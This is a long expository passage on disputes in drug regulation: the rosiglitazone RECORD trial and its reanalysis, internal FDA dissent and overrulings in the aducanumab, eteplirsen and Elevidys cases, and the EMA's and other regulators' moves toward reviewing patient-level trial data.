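Rosiglitazone (Avandia) is a GlaxoSmithKline drug that lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic published a meta-analysis of 42 trials in the New England Journal of Medicine. The odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher on rosiglitazone, with a confidence interval of 3 to 98 percent. The odds of cardiovascular death were 64 percent higher, which was just short of statistical significance.

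The evidence was thin, with 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups. Because more patients had taken rosiglitazone, the raw rates were nearly equal, at about 0.55 percent on the drug and 0.59 percent in the comparison groups. The excess appears only when the groups are compared within each trial, which is the right method, as in the pooled example with frail and healthier patients. Nissen and Wolski worked mostly from summaries that the company had posted online, so they had no dates for the heart attacks and no way to check the diagnoses. Most of the trials were short and were not designed to look for heart problems.

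GlaxoSmithKline's RECORD trial tested whether its diabetes drug rosiglitazone caused cardiovascular harm. The European regulator had required the trial when it approved the drug in 2000, according to *Rosiglitazone* (2010), a BMJ investigation. RECORD enrolled 4,447 patients who were already taking one of two standard diabetes drugs, randomly assigned them to add either rosiglitazone or the other standard drug, and followed them for more than five years. In 2009 the investigators reported almost identical numbers of cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions in the two groups.

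But RECORD was an open-label trial, so doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone. A committee judged the suspected heart attacks without knowing which patients were on the drug, but it saw only the cases that the sites and the company sent. A doctor who believed in the drug might be slower to send one. Thomas Marciniak, the FDA physician who also criticized the rivaroxaban and ticagrelor trials, checked for this by reading 549 case report forms from 56 sites. Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested* reports that he found a major problem in one form in four and told an advisory committee in July 2010 that nobody could rely on RECORD to judge the drug's safety. Some patients on rosiglitazone appeared to have had heart problems that were not counted in the trial.

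The dispute was partly about definitions. Critics said that silent heart attacks, which cause no symptoms and show up only on a later heart tracing, were missing from the results. GlaxoSmithKline answered that it had not removed them, because they had never been an endpoint.

FDA leaders generally accepted RECORD's findings, but the agency's staff scientists did not, Medical Xpress (2013) reported. Twelve of the committee's 33 members voted to withdraw rosiglitazone, according to Citeline's *Avandia RECORD Study Re-Analysis To Get FDA Committee Scrutiny*. That September, Europe took the drug off the market, and the FDA limited it to patients who could not control their diabetes with other drugs. The agency also ordered GlaxoSmithKline to pay for an independent review of every possible endpoint in RECORD.

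The Duke Clinical Research Institute, which later reviewed the avacopan trial, did the work. Its staff searched the whole trial database by computer and read the case report forms by hand. They looked for patients who had dropped out of contact, and they asked the sites for more hospital records. The abstract of their study, posted by Stanford Health Care, says that a blinded panel then judged every suspected event twice, under the original definitions and under newer FDA ones. The computer search alone flagged 2,052 suspected heart attacks. The results hardly moved:

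| Hazard ratio for rosiglitazone (confidence interval) | Original RECORD | Duke review |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

The FDA took the review to a new advisory committee in June 2013. MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data* reported that Preston Dunnmon, an FDA medical reviewer, called the work comprehensive and said there was no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the outcomes. Marciniak disagreed, saying that GlaxoSmithKline might not have given Duke complete data and that the FDA should have supplied it instead, according to BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013). His complaint about the procedure was reasonable, since GlaxoSmithKline had supplied the files from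 its own trial, but it would have been stronger had he shown that particular cases were missing from Duke's review.

Thirteen committee members voted to loosen the restrictions, seven to remove them, five to keep them and one to withdraw the drug, according to Healio (2013). In November the FDA lifted the limits on who could receive rosiglitazone. It kept mainly a training program for prescribers, which it dropped in 2015. BioCentury's *FDA easing Avandia restrictions* (2013) reported that the agency said the review gave "adequate assurance" that the earlier warning sign no longer justified the restrictions. By then few doctors wanted to prescribe the drug.

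Duke's review overturned Marciniak's conclusion but not necessarily his observations. He may well have been right that many forms had problems, but the errors had little effect on the comparison in Duke's blinded recount of every patient. His sample of forms could reveal carelessness in RECORD, but measuring its effect on the results required a full recount.

The review did not prove that rosiglitazone is safe for the heart either, and committee members still had concerns about the drug, according to NEJM. The confidence interval for heart attacks runs up to 1.59, so it includes the 43 percent increase that Nissen and Wolski had estimated. The blinded panel also could not undo the effects of the trial's open-label design. Doctors knew which patients were taking rosiglitazone and prescribed statins to more of them. Statins prevent heart attacks, so they could have masked some of the harm.

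In 2020, a Yale-led team published an analysis of patient-level data from 33 rosiglitazone trials, which GlaxoSmithKline had since agreed to share. They found more heart attacks in the patients' records than in the company's summaries. The odds of a heart attack were 17 percent higher on rosiglitazone, but the confidence interval ran from 8 percent lower to 51 percent higher. Heart failure was clearly more common on the drug, as doctors already knew. Rosiglitazone may cause some heart attacks, but probably fewer than the 2007 estimate suggested.

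### The records each check required

The people who found these discrepancies needed very different amounts of data:

| Case | How the discrepancy emerged | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | Counting heart attacks to the end of the trial | The final adverse event dataset |
| CLASS | Comparing the paper with the protocol and full follow-up | The protocols, the date of each ulcer complication, and the case descriptions |
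| Antidepressants | Recoding events blind, then pooling the trials | Case descriptions and patient-level data from every company |
| RECORD, 2010 | Reading a sample of case report forms | The forms for 549 patients |
| RECORD, 2013 | Searching for every possible event and judging it blind | The whole database, the forms, and more records from the sites |

A journal could have caught the problems with VIGOR and CLASS by asking for the protocol and the final dataset before publication. The antidepressant analysis combined trials from several companies, each of which held only its own, so no journal or company could have done it.

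RECORD was the hardest trial to check. The FDA does not routinely receive the report forms of patients who survive a possible heart attack and stay in the trial, like the hypothetical patient 042, or the hospital records that could settle the diagnosis. Even with the company's cooperation, the advisory committee could not vote on the result until more than two and a half years after the FDA's order.

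## When reviewers disagree with their superiors

In 2010 Marciniak and his superiors had the same RECORD files and disagreed about whether the trial could show anything about rosiglitazone's safety. A reviewer can put a dissent in writing, argue it before more senior officials and sometimes present it in public, but one official signs the decision and may overrule everyone below them.

### How a disagreement moves up

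If the statistician on the migraine application recommends refusal because the result stops being significant when dropouts count as failures, but the medical officer recommends approval, each explains their reasons in a written review. The signing official then decides and writes a memo explaining the decision and how they considered the rejected view. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the signing official is usually an office director. For a new use of an existing drug, it is a division director, one level lower.

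Under the drug center's rules in FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), staff should settle disagreements informally and at the lowest level they can. The aim is "alignment", meaning that people support a decision even if they would have decided differently. If talking fails, the statistician can file a dispute statement with the official one level above the decision-maker. Because statisticians and medical officers report to different offices, that official should also consult managers of equal rank on the statistics side. The statistician can repeat the appeal at each level up to the center director. Whoever decides the appeal should also sign the decision on the drug.

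For urgent and serious cases, the statistician can go straight to the center director and ask for a review panel. The center's ombuds consults the director and has five business days to accept or reject the request. The panel includes one person from a list the statistician may supply. It has up to 35 business days to review the case, and the director then has five more to decide. Including the time to appoint the panel, the process can take about ten weeks, a long time in an eight-month priority review.

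An appeal must rest on the information the first decision-maker saw, and the center treats a new analysis of old data as new information. If the statistician appeals with a new tipping-point table, the case goes back to the first decision-maker. This rule stops people from changing their argument at every level, but it also penalizes a reviewer who finds the decisive calculation late.

A reviewer who disagrees with a center director's decision can appeal only to the commissioner. Agency-wide rules require the center director to issue a written decision first. The center for vaccines and other biological products has its own procedure, which gives its director 30 days to rule. The commissioner can also step in without an appeal, because FDA's *General Redelegations of Authority from the Commissioner to Other Officers* (2025) lets the commissioner keep using every power delegated to staff.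 Companies that object to a decision use a separate FDA procedure.

These routes work best when the center director was not already involved in the disagreement. If the director overrules the reviewers, they cannot use the panel, because it is available only before the director has ruled. The rules forbid retaliation against dissenters, but enforcement depends on managers.

An advisory committee meeting can make a dispute public, as it did when Marciniak spoke against rivaroxaban and the RECORD trial, but it is not part of the appeal system. The FDA decides whether to hold a meeting and what to ask the committee, so a dissenting reviewer cannot count on one.

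### Why safety staff advise and the approving office decides

After approval, a separate group, now called the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, monitors the drug. Its staff read reports of side effects and study insurance and hospital records. They can recommend a warning or a withdrawal, but the office that approved the drug normally makes the decision.

The argument for this arrangement is that the approving office knows the trials and the patients who benefit. Someone who spends their time reading reports of liver failure may undervalue a drug that helps most people who take it. Such reports are also weak evidence, because they rarely include how many people took the drug or what would have happened without it. Doctors might also get conflicting advice if two offices could each issue orders.

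The argument against letting the officials who approved a drug decide whether to restrict it is that restricting it means admitting they may have made a mistake. They may also have spent years working with the company. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine recommended giving the drug-approval and safety offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval. The FDA gave safety staff more influence and a way to appeal decisions, but still had a single official sign them.

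Neither office has a clearly better record. Safety staff were right about rofecoxib before the approving office acted. Some safety staff wanted rosiglitazone off the market, but the decision to restrict it instead looks better after the Duke review. Joint authority would probably help most when the safety problem bears on the approving office's own judgment.

### How often reviewers disagree

In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (2020), MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues read the published reviews of all 174 new drugs the FDA approved from 2011 through 2015. They looked for reviewers or managers who disagreed about whether to approve the drug, who should take it, or the conditions of approval.

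| Subject of the disagreement | Drugs | Share of 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the subjects below | 42 | 24% |
| Whether to approve | 12 | 7% |
| Which patients should take it | 10 | 6% |
| Warnings, required studies, label wording and other conditions | 35 | 20% |

Some drugs had more than one kind of disagreement. Approval was in dispute for 12 drugs, including ticagrelor. The FDA attached a required study or a risk-management program to the approval of 11 of them, which suggests that dissent often leads to extra conditions. Most of the 155 recorded disagreements were between disciplines or with managers, and only 18 were between reviewers in the same discipline.

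The study covered only approved drugs, so it missed every case in which a manager refused a drug that reviewers supported. It also missed doubts that nobody wrote down, so the 7 percent is not the rate at which superiors overrule staff. The researchers did not check whether the dissenters were right.

### Aducanumab

Biogen's aducanumab (Aduhelm) removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The company ran two phase 3 trials of the same design, Studies 301 and 302, each with about 1,640 patients in the early stages of the disease. The primary endpoint was the change on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

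An interim analysis in December 2018 covered about half the patients and predicted that neither trial would succeed. Biogen stopped both for futility in March 2019. Patients had kept returning for visits in the meantime, and with the extra data, Study 302 showed that patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo, or about 22 percent. In Study 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo (p = 0.83).

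Biogen and the FDA's neuroscience office set out to explain the difference. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022) includes minutes of their "collaborative workstream," which began in July 2019 with a joint leadership team due to meet twice a week. The workstream's first task was to "virtually complete" the trials, using models to estimate what would have happened if they had run to the end.

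The neuroscience office had serious arguments for its position. The interim analysis had wrongly assumed that the drug would work equally well in both trials. Partway through, Biogen had raised the dose for patients with a gene variant that makes brain swelling more likely. Study 302 had started later, so more of its patients got the full dose for long enough. A few high-dose patients in Study 301 also declined unusually fast. A small earlier trial, Study 103, also favored the drug, and larger doses removed more amyloid.

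The agency's statistician, Tristan Massie, answered these points one by one:

- The plan tested endpoints in a fixed order, and the low dose failed in Study 302, so the secondary endpoints after it could not add much support.
- Among patients who enrolled after the dose change in Study 302, the low dose did better than the high dose. In Study 301 the two doses did about equally well after the change. Neither result fits the theory that Study 301 failed because its patients got too little drug.
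- Leaving out three of the four fastest decliners did not change the result of Study 301.
- Within Study 302, patients who lost more amyloid did not clearly do better.

Massie presented this view to other statisticians in September 2019. After October, the neuroscience office left the statistics team out of working meetings with Biogen, though the team still attended formal ones. The neuroscience office said it did not realize how deep the disagreement was until about ten days before the advisory committee's briefing papers were due. By then nobody wanted to delay the committee meeting, and the dispute never reached the center director through the appeal procedure.

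The committee received one briefing document, written jointly by the FDA and Biogen, with Massie's dissent in an appendix starting on page 246. The main text did not persuade the members. In November 2020, ten of the eleven voted that Study 302 could not serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, and one was uncertain. FDA reviewers later wrote an extensive rebuttal and cited results from two other amyloid drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*.

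In spring 2021 a council of senior FDA officials discussed the application twice. Most members thought the evidence fell short of the standard for full approval and wanted a third trial. One suggested accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit. The minutes record no further discussion of the idea, but the FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2021, with amyloid as the surrogate. The agency had told the advisory committee that it was not using amyloid as a surrogate. Three committee members resigned in protest.

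The leadership reasoned that the disease is fatal, patients had few options, and many would accept uncertainty. Accelerated approval had also given cancer patients early access to useful drugs. One council member countered that a mistaken approval would be worse than a mistaken refusal, because millions might take a useless drug that can cause brain swelling and bleeding.

Staff of the two House committees concluded in December 2022 that the FDA's contacts with Biogen had been atypical and poorly documented, citing at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive emails in a year. The agency's own review had been milder. It found that the collaboration exceeded the norm in some respects but served public health, and that a joint briefing document was the wrong choice when FDA staff disagreed. The agency's criticism of the joint document is easier to accept than its defense of the collaboration.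 Helping a company understand its data is reasonable, but people who have spent a year building an explanation with the company are poorly placed to judge that explanation.

Medicare limited coverage mostly to patients in trials, and few people took the drug. In January 2024 Biogen said it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, citing its priorities rather than safety or effectiveness. Two other amyloid drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, have modestly slowed decline in large trials. Those results support the leadership's view that removing amyloid can help, but they do not show whether aducanumab did.

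### Eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lose muscle because they make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibers. Sarepta's eteplirsen (Exondys 51) helps cells skip a faulty stretch of the gene and make a shortened version of the protein. The drug is suitable for about 14 percent of patients.

The main trial had 12 boys, only four of whom received placebo for 24 weeks. After that, all the boys took the drug, and Sarepta compared their walking distance with that of boys in European patient records. Because walking tests depend on effort and the families knew the boys were on the drug, FDA reviewers gave the comparison little weight.

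The reviewers focused on dystrophin. Sarepta's investigators had reported that about half of the boys' muscle fibers contained some, but a fiber with a faint trace counted the same as a normal one. When the laboratory measured the total amount after about three and a half years of treatment, the average was 0.93 percent of normal. In April 2016 an advisory committee voted 7 to 6 that Sarepta had not shown this level was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The FDA then asked for samples from a second trial. In 12 boys, dystrophin had risen over 48 weeks from 0.16 to 0.44 percent of normal.

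Ellis Unger, the office director who would normally have signed the decision, wanted to reject eteplirsen. He accepted that the drug produced some dystrophin but saw no evidence that so little could help. He thought approval would give families false hope, expose boys to weekly infusions, and encourage other companies to submit equally weak data.

Janet Woodcock, the center director, overruled Unger in July 2016. The law requires only that a surrogate be reasonably likely to predict benefit, and Woodcock argued that nobody knew the minimum useful amount of dystrophin; some patients with a milder form of the disease had low levels of it. Duchenne is rare and fatal, the drug appeared fairly safe, and Sarepta would have to run a confirmatory trial. Colleagues also reported that Woodcock had worried about whether the company could raise money for further research, which is a poor reason to find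 a drug effective.

Unger appealed, and an agency board reviewed the case. Its chair, acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, sharply criticized the evidence. Commissioner Robert Califf nevertheless deferred to Woodcock's judgment, and the FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016.

Eight years later, eteplirsen's confirmatory trial was still unfinished. By then the FDA had approved three similar drugs for other mutations, and the only confirmatory trial completed, of viltolarsen, had found no significant improvement in how fast boys stood up. Unger's warning about precedent was therefore well founded. It was still unknown whether eteplirsen helps, partly because approval made it less urgent to find out.

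### Four reviewers who dissented

David Graham, a safety officer, studied the records of 1.4 million Kaiser Permanente patients and found that high-dose rofecoxib roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease. His managers thought the conclusions went beyond what an observational study could support and pressed for changes. Merck withdrew the drug soon afterward. In November 2004 Graham told the Senate that the FDA could not protect the public from another case like it, and he named five other drugs that concerned him. Later trials and pooled analyses confirmed the danger of rofecoxib, though Graham's estimate of 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases of serious heart disease rested on rough assumptions. Two of the five other drugs, Bextra and Meridia, left the market over safety, while a third, Crestor, is still a widely used statin.

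Andrew Mosholder analyzed the pediatric antidepressant trials, concluded in early 2004 that the drugs nearly doubled suicidal events, and wanted the FDA to discourage their use in children, except for fluoxetine. Managers kept his conclusion off the February advisory committee's agenda because they wanted the Columbia experts to classify the events first. That classification produced almost the same ratio, and the boxed warning followed in October. Waiting was scientifically sound, but the managers had no good reason to keep a preliminary result from the committee. Prescriptions to young people fell after the warning, and researchers still argue about whether untreated depression then did more harm.

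Marciniak was often right about the state of the data but less often right about what it meant. The agency agreed with Marciniak about rivaroxaban but overruled the objections to ticagrelor. Duke's recount contradicted Marciniak's conclusion about RECORD. Marciniak also argued that angiotensin receptor blockers, a common class of blood pressure drugs, caused lung cancer. The FDA's 2011 pooled analysis of 31 trials with about 156,000 patients had found no increase in cancer. Marciniak kept making the argument after leaving the agency, but the FDA did not add a warning.

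David Ross, who reviewed the safety of Ketek, objected to relying on a file that contained a fraudulent study. An advisory committee had voted 11 to 1 for the drug in January 2003 without hearing about the fraud. FDA leaders argued that reports from countries where Ketek was already on sale were reassuring. Ross left the agency and testified to Congress in February 2007. The day before he testified, the FDA withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses, sinusitis and bronchitis, because the risk of liver failure and other harms was too high for infections that often clear up without treatment.

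### Overrulings since 2023

In the next major case, a center director again approved a Sarepta drug for Duchenne, a gene therapy called Elevidys that delivers instructions for a miniature dystrophin. Its first placebo-controlled trial, in 41 boys, showed no clear benefit overall, and three review teams recommended against approval. An advisory committee voted 8 to 6 in favor. In June 2023 Peter Marks, head of the biologics center, granted accelerated approval for ages four and five. According to Marks's *Center Director Decisional Memo*, treated boys of that age had gained 4.3 points on a movement scale, compared with 1.9 for those on placebo. Nobody had planned to test that age group separately, but Marks thought the result plausible because boys with Duchenne start to decline at about six.

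The next trial tested this. The advantage in four- and five-year-olds shrank from 2.4 points to 1.3 and was not statistically significant. For all 125 boys it was 0.65 points (p = 0.24), so the trial failed. But boys on Elevidys got up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster and covered ten meters 0.42 seconds faster, relative to placebo.

In *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum*, Singer and Wang (2024) recommended refusing approval. Sarepta had no plan for controlling false positives on these secondary endpoints, so the reviewers could not tell a real effect from chance. The differences were also small, and two randomized trials had now missed their main goal.

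Marks overruled them again in June 2024 and extended approval to all patients aged four and over except those with certain mutations. In a second memo, he pointed out that the FDA had accepted two of the timed tests as primary endpoints for other Duchenne drugs, including Duvyzat. He also wrote that several measures favored Elevidys, that boys with more of the new protein tended to move faster, and that a partial benefit could allow a child to keep climbing stairs. When he compared the results with published estimates of the smallest change that matters, two tests met the threshold and the ten-meter test fell slightly short.

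Marks granted accelerated approval for boys who could no longer walk, using data from eight patients, while a larger trial was under way. Two nonwalking boys later died of liver failure. In November 2025 the FDA removed the approval for nonwalking patients and added a boxed warning, according to AABB's *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy* (2025). The reviewers had not predicted these deaths and had agreed with Marks about safety, but a risk of fatal liver failure is much harder to accept when nobody has shown that the treatment works.

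Superiors have also been stricter than their staff. In May 2025 Vinay Prasad, Marks's successor, limited Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine to people over 65 and younger people at higher risk. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots* reported that Prasad did the same with a Moderna vaccine. Career reviewers had supported broader use and considered the existing evidence of protection sufficient. Prasad argued that most people now had some immunity and that healthy younger people were unlikely to become severely ill, so even rare side effects might outweigh the benefit. He wanted new randomized trials in that group.

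In February 2026, Prasad reportedly overruled staff and refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Moderna said the objection was that its trial's comparison group received a standard flu shot rather than the stronger kind recommended for older people. That is a legitimate criticism, but reviewers usually deal with it during a review. The agency reversed itself within a week, after Moderna proposed another study in older adults. *This Week at FDA* also cited a Politico report that President Trump had complained to Commissioner Makary before the reversal.

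The best-documented refusal involved Tzield, a Sanofi drug that slows the loss of insulin production in type 1 diabetes. Sanofi wanted to extend its use to recently diagnosed patients. The reviewers unanimously supported accelerated approval based on C-peptide, a marker of how much insulin the body still makes. Tracy Beth Høeg, the acting head of the drug center, objected at three meetings of a council that voted on applications in the national priority voucher program. On April 9, 2026, she told the reviewers that approval was impossible. The agency then missed its deadline to hold an advisory committee meeting first.

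Høeg was concerned about diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood), cancer, and reactivation of the Epstein-Barr virus. The agency's virus specialists considered reactivation biologically plausible and recommended a boxed warning. Asking for a public meeting was reasonable because the benefit was measured by a surrogate and the patients included children as young as eight. But the reviewers had examined the individual cases and concluded that the drug was unlikely to have caused the ketoacidosis and that nobody could link it to the cancers.

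Høeg left the agency in May. The new acting director, Michael Davis, read the file, agreed with the reviewers and canceled the committee meeting. According to the memo Davis signed, authority to decide on this application belonged to the division director or deputy. The agency approved the drug on June 12 for patients aged 8 to 17, a narrower group than Sanofi had requested, according to the FDA's *Approval Package* (2026).

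FDA leaders also face pressure to overrule staff. In Axios' *The cloud over the FDA has not yet lifted* (2026), Senator Ron Johnson complained about refusals of drugs for rare diseases, said career researchers' bias seemed to be "no", and urged Makary to overrule them. Such a policy would lead to more approvals like those of eteplirsen and Elevidys.

Marks and Høeg both overruled their staff, Marks to approve a drug and Høeg to block one. Marks explained his decision in writing, so anyone can compare his account of the timed tests with the reviewers' and judge which is more convincing. Høeg left no written analysis of the Tzield data in the file, so Davis could only list the concerns Høeg had raised aloud and compare them with the reviewers' written findings.

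## How European and other regulators handle patient-level data

Tristan Massie could test Biogen's explanation for the aducanumab trial results because the FDA had every patient's record. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates most new drugs for the European Union, normally works from the company's reports and tables instead. Its experts still recommended refusing aducanumab. That raises the question of how useful the FDA's extra data are, and Europe is about to spend considerable effort on the assumption that they are useful.

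### How EMA reviews a drug

EMA's own staff do only part of the assessment. Each EU country has a member on the agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, and the committee picks two of them to lead the review of each drug. Teams at those two members' national agencies read the application and write the assessments. The committee then adopts an opinion, and the European Commission makes the legally binding decision.

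The teams rely mostly on the clinical study report, the company's full account of one trial, which can run to thousands of pages. Companies send individual records only as PDF listings, if at all, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. In the invented heart-drug trial, the laboratory table had 450,000 rows. At 40 rows a page, that would be an 11,250-page PDF, which a statistician would have to turn back into a dataset before calculating anything.

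| | FDA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Trial data in the application | Datasets in standard formats, with programs | Study reports, summary tables, some PDF listings |
| Main reviewers | The agency's own staff | Teams from two national agencies |
| Who usually runs an extra analysis | An FDA statistician, the company or both | The company |
| Time for a standard review | 12 months from receipt, for a new active ingredient | 210 days, not counting pauses for the company's answers |
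| Who decides | An FDA official | The European Commission, on the committee's opinion |

The committee usually sends its main list of questions on day 120 and any remaining ones on day 180. The clock stops, often for months, while the company answers. Companies have increasingly asked for longer pauses, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Says No To Extending Clock-Stops For Immature Marketing Applications*.

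A good assessor can do a lot with summary tables. In the invented migraine trial, for example, the study report would give the number of responders and dropouts in each group, and the assessor could reproduce the entire tipping-point table from those numbers with a calculator.

Other checks need patient-level records. The trial's side effect table split drowsy patients among four overlapping terms, so the table alone shows only that between 7 and 22 patients on the drug were drowsy. An FDA reviewer can use the records to count each patient once and get 19. Without the records, the European assessor also couldn't recount headache days from the diaries, and would probably miss the program's rule about headaches that run past midnight.

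The assessor can ask the company to run these analyses, and companies generally do. But the company is checking its own work with its own programs, and it knows what the regulator suspects. If the results raise a new question, the assessor may have to wait for the next round to ask it, while an FDA statistician can just run another analysis.

EMA has always had the legal power to obtain patient-level data, but it has not routinely requested it. Under Article 7(c) of the current regulation, the committee can require a company to supplement its application, and the company must answer fully and on time. EMA's *Questions and Answers about the clinical study data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2025) states that this power covers patient-level data.

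### The pilot that began in 2022

In September 2022, EMA and the national agencies began a pilot to see how assessors would use patient-level datasets. Companies volunteered, and the national teams leading the review also had to agree. The companies sent their data in SDTM and ADaM, the standard formats that the FDA requires, and met the analysts to explain the files. The agencies planned to try having the data analyzed by the national teams, by EMA's staff, and by a data center at the Danish Medicines Agency working under contract.

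The analysts did not consult the company before running an analysis, but they shared the method and results so that it could respond. They used the data for three purposes:

- Benefit and harm. Analysts could repeat the company's analyses or add new ones, as the FDA does.
- Drug concentration and effect. Analysts could model how the dose affects the level of drug in the blood, and how that level affects the patient. This helps in judging whether the company picked the right dose.
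- Choice of sites to inspect. Analysts could look for clinics with odd results, like clinic 12 in the migraine trial, before inspectors planned their visits.

The pilot had taken in five applications by December 2023 and ten by June 2025. Of the ten, six were full applications for new medicines, two were for biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs) and two were for changes to medicines already on the market, according to *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025). Four of the ten concerned cancer. None concerned heart disease, the field that produced many of the FDA's hardest disputes over event counts. EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) reported a total of thirteen applications by December 2025. This was a small sample, given that EMA's committee recommended 114 medicines for approval in 2024 alone. It was also self-selected, because companies that doubted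 their own data were unlikely to volunteer.

EMA surveyed the participants in December 2023. In its interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, 83 percent of respondents saw added value in having the data at the time of submission, and 93 percent saw value in using them to choose inspection sites. The 83 percent is less impressive than it looks because it counts anyone who saw value in at least one of five areas, which ranged from better understanding of the application to better teamwork. The report's summary doesn't give the number of respondents, but with five applications it can't have been very large.

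A survey like this can show whether assessors liked having the data and found them usable, but not whether the data changed or improved their decisions. The respondents had chosen to take part, and nobody assessed the same applications without the data for comparison. Participants said they had fewer questions for companies because they could answer some themselves. This is plausible, but EMA could have counted the questions. Since two national teams lead each review, EMA could also have given the datasets to only one team and compared the two teams' conclusions.

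The interim report is more convincing about the problems, which participants had less reason to exaggerate. Few people in the network of agencies knew the data standards well. Experience of analyzing trial data varied, and the agencies needed more statistical programmers, biostatisticians and people who could model drug concentrations. By the end of 2023, the national teams and the Danish contractor had carried out analyses, but EMA's staff had not. EMA nevertheless found no sign that the extra work had harmed any assessment.

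Participants thought that detailed reanalysis was most useful for complicated applications and for drugs whose benefits and risks were in dispute. EMA therefore suggested simple descriptive analyses for every application and deeper ones for some. That would be a sensible use of scarce statisticians, but only if the simple analyses are good enough to detect problems. For example, reviewers would not spot the problem with the migraine drug in a table that counts side effects term by term.

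EMA planned to publish a final report in late 2025 and a follow-up in late 2026. It does not appear to have published either, and its page on the pilot lists only the interim report. The agency has extended the pilot until further notice. In the January 2026 report, the two officials who lead the data group wrote that the pilot had "proven successful". They may be right, but the published evidence for this is still the 2023 survey.

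EMA ran a separate pilot with data from animal studies. By December 2025 it had received standardized animal data with 27 applications and had analyzed 15 of them.

### What the new European law requires

The EU has since decided the main question by legislation. Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 was published in the Official Journal on December 3, 2026, and enters into force on December 23, with most provisions applying from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for pediatric drug research.

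In February, negotiators settled a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026). Under Article 6, a company's file for certain types of application to EMA "shall include the electronic submission of raw data". With that wording, companies would submit the data routinely, without EMA having to ask. Lawyers and translators revise such texts before publication, which can change the numbering and phrasing but is not supposed to change the substance.

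The sentence covers three types of application: the standard application for a new medicine, the "hybrid" application for a product that resembles an existing drug but differs enough to need some trials of its own, and the equivalent of a hybrid application for biological products. It does not cover ordinary generics and biosimilars, so EMA would not routinely receive the datasets that could expose another laboratory like Synapse, which European regulators caught through an inspection. EMA can still request the data for a generic, as it can now.

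Much depends on rules still to come. The sentence does not specify which trials or file formats it covers, and refers instead to Annex II of a companion directive. EMA, the Commission and the member states also plan to issue guidance, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. Pharmaceutical Online's *The EU Overhauls Pharma Laws* reported in November that the Commission and its partners have more than 100 implementing measures to prepare. Article 6 concerns applications for an authorization, and a company that wants to add a new use to a drug already on the market applies under other provisions. At the FDA, applications to add a use have included one for rivaroxaban after a heart attack.

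Under the February compromise text (Council of the EU, 2026), the directive would also let national authorities inspect contractors that prepare an applicant's evidence or data. Authorities could inspect where they see a need, particularly if they suspect violations. The power would cover firms like PPD, the contractor in the Ketek and ARISTOTLE trials.

The reform cuts EMA's review from 210 days to 180, as RAPS's *EU legislators reach agreement* noted, just as assessors start to receive datasets that many of them have never used. EMA expects the data to save time by answering questions early. The agencies have two years to train people and build storage for the files, and in 2023 the pilot's participants couldn't agree on whether storage should be central or national. In 2029, companies may be sending the data while only the larger national agencies make much use of them.

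The companies should find it easier, since those that sell drugs in the United States already prepare the same datasets for the FDA.

### Japan, China and Australia

Japan made this change earlier. Its regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), ran pilots in the mid-2010s, began accepting standardized datasets with new drug applications in October 2016, and made them compulsory in April 2020. Companies send SDTM and ADaM data for the trials that provide the main evidence on efficacy, safety and dosage, and for certain early trials. PMDA's reviewers then run their own analyses.

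PMDA has roughly a thousand staff for drugs, devices and safety monitoring, far fewer than the FDA, so an agency doesn't need the FDA's size to receive and use patient-level data. But PMDA is a single organization with one set of reviewers and one computer system, whereas EMA has to get national agencies in 27 countries to take part. Japan also gave itself longer to prepare. There seems to be no good public measure of how often PMDA's analyses have changed a decision.

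China's regulator has asked for trial databases since October 2020, when its guidance on them took effect. The guidance recommends but does not require the same international standards. Earlier, in July 2015, the agency told companies to check the trial data behind 1,622 pending applications and warned of penalties for fraud. Companies withdrew most of the applications. Some probably did so because their paperwork was poor rather than because their data were false, but reanalysis would have been a very slow way to find either problem.

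Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration has tried out the analysis of individual patient data in a pilot of its own.

### What EMA publishes

EMA has been more open than most regulators with the documents it does receive. Under a policy adopted in 2014, it publishes the clinical reports that companies submit, including study reports, protocols and statistical analysis plans, after removing details that could identify patients. Publication began in October 2016 but stopped at the end of 2018, when the agency was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. Except for reports on COVID-19 products, it did not resume until September 2023, starting with new active ingredients.

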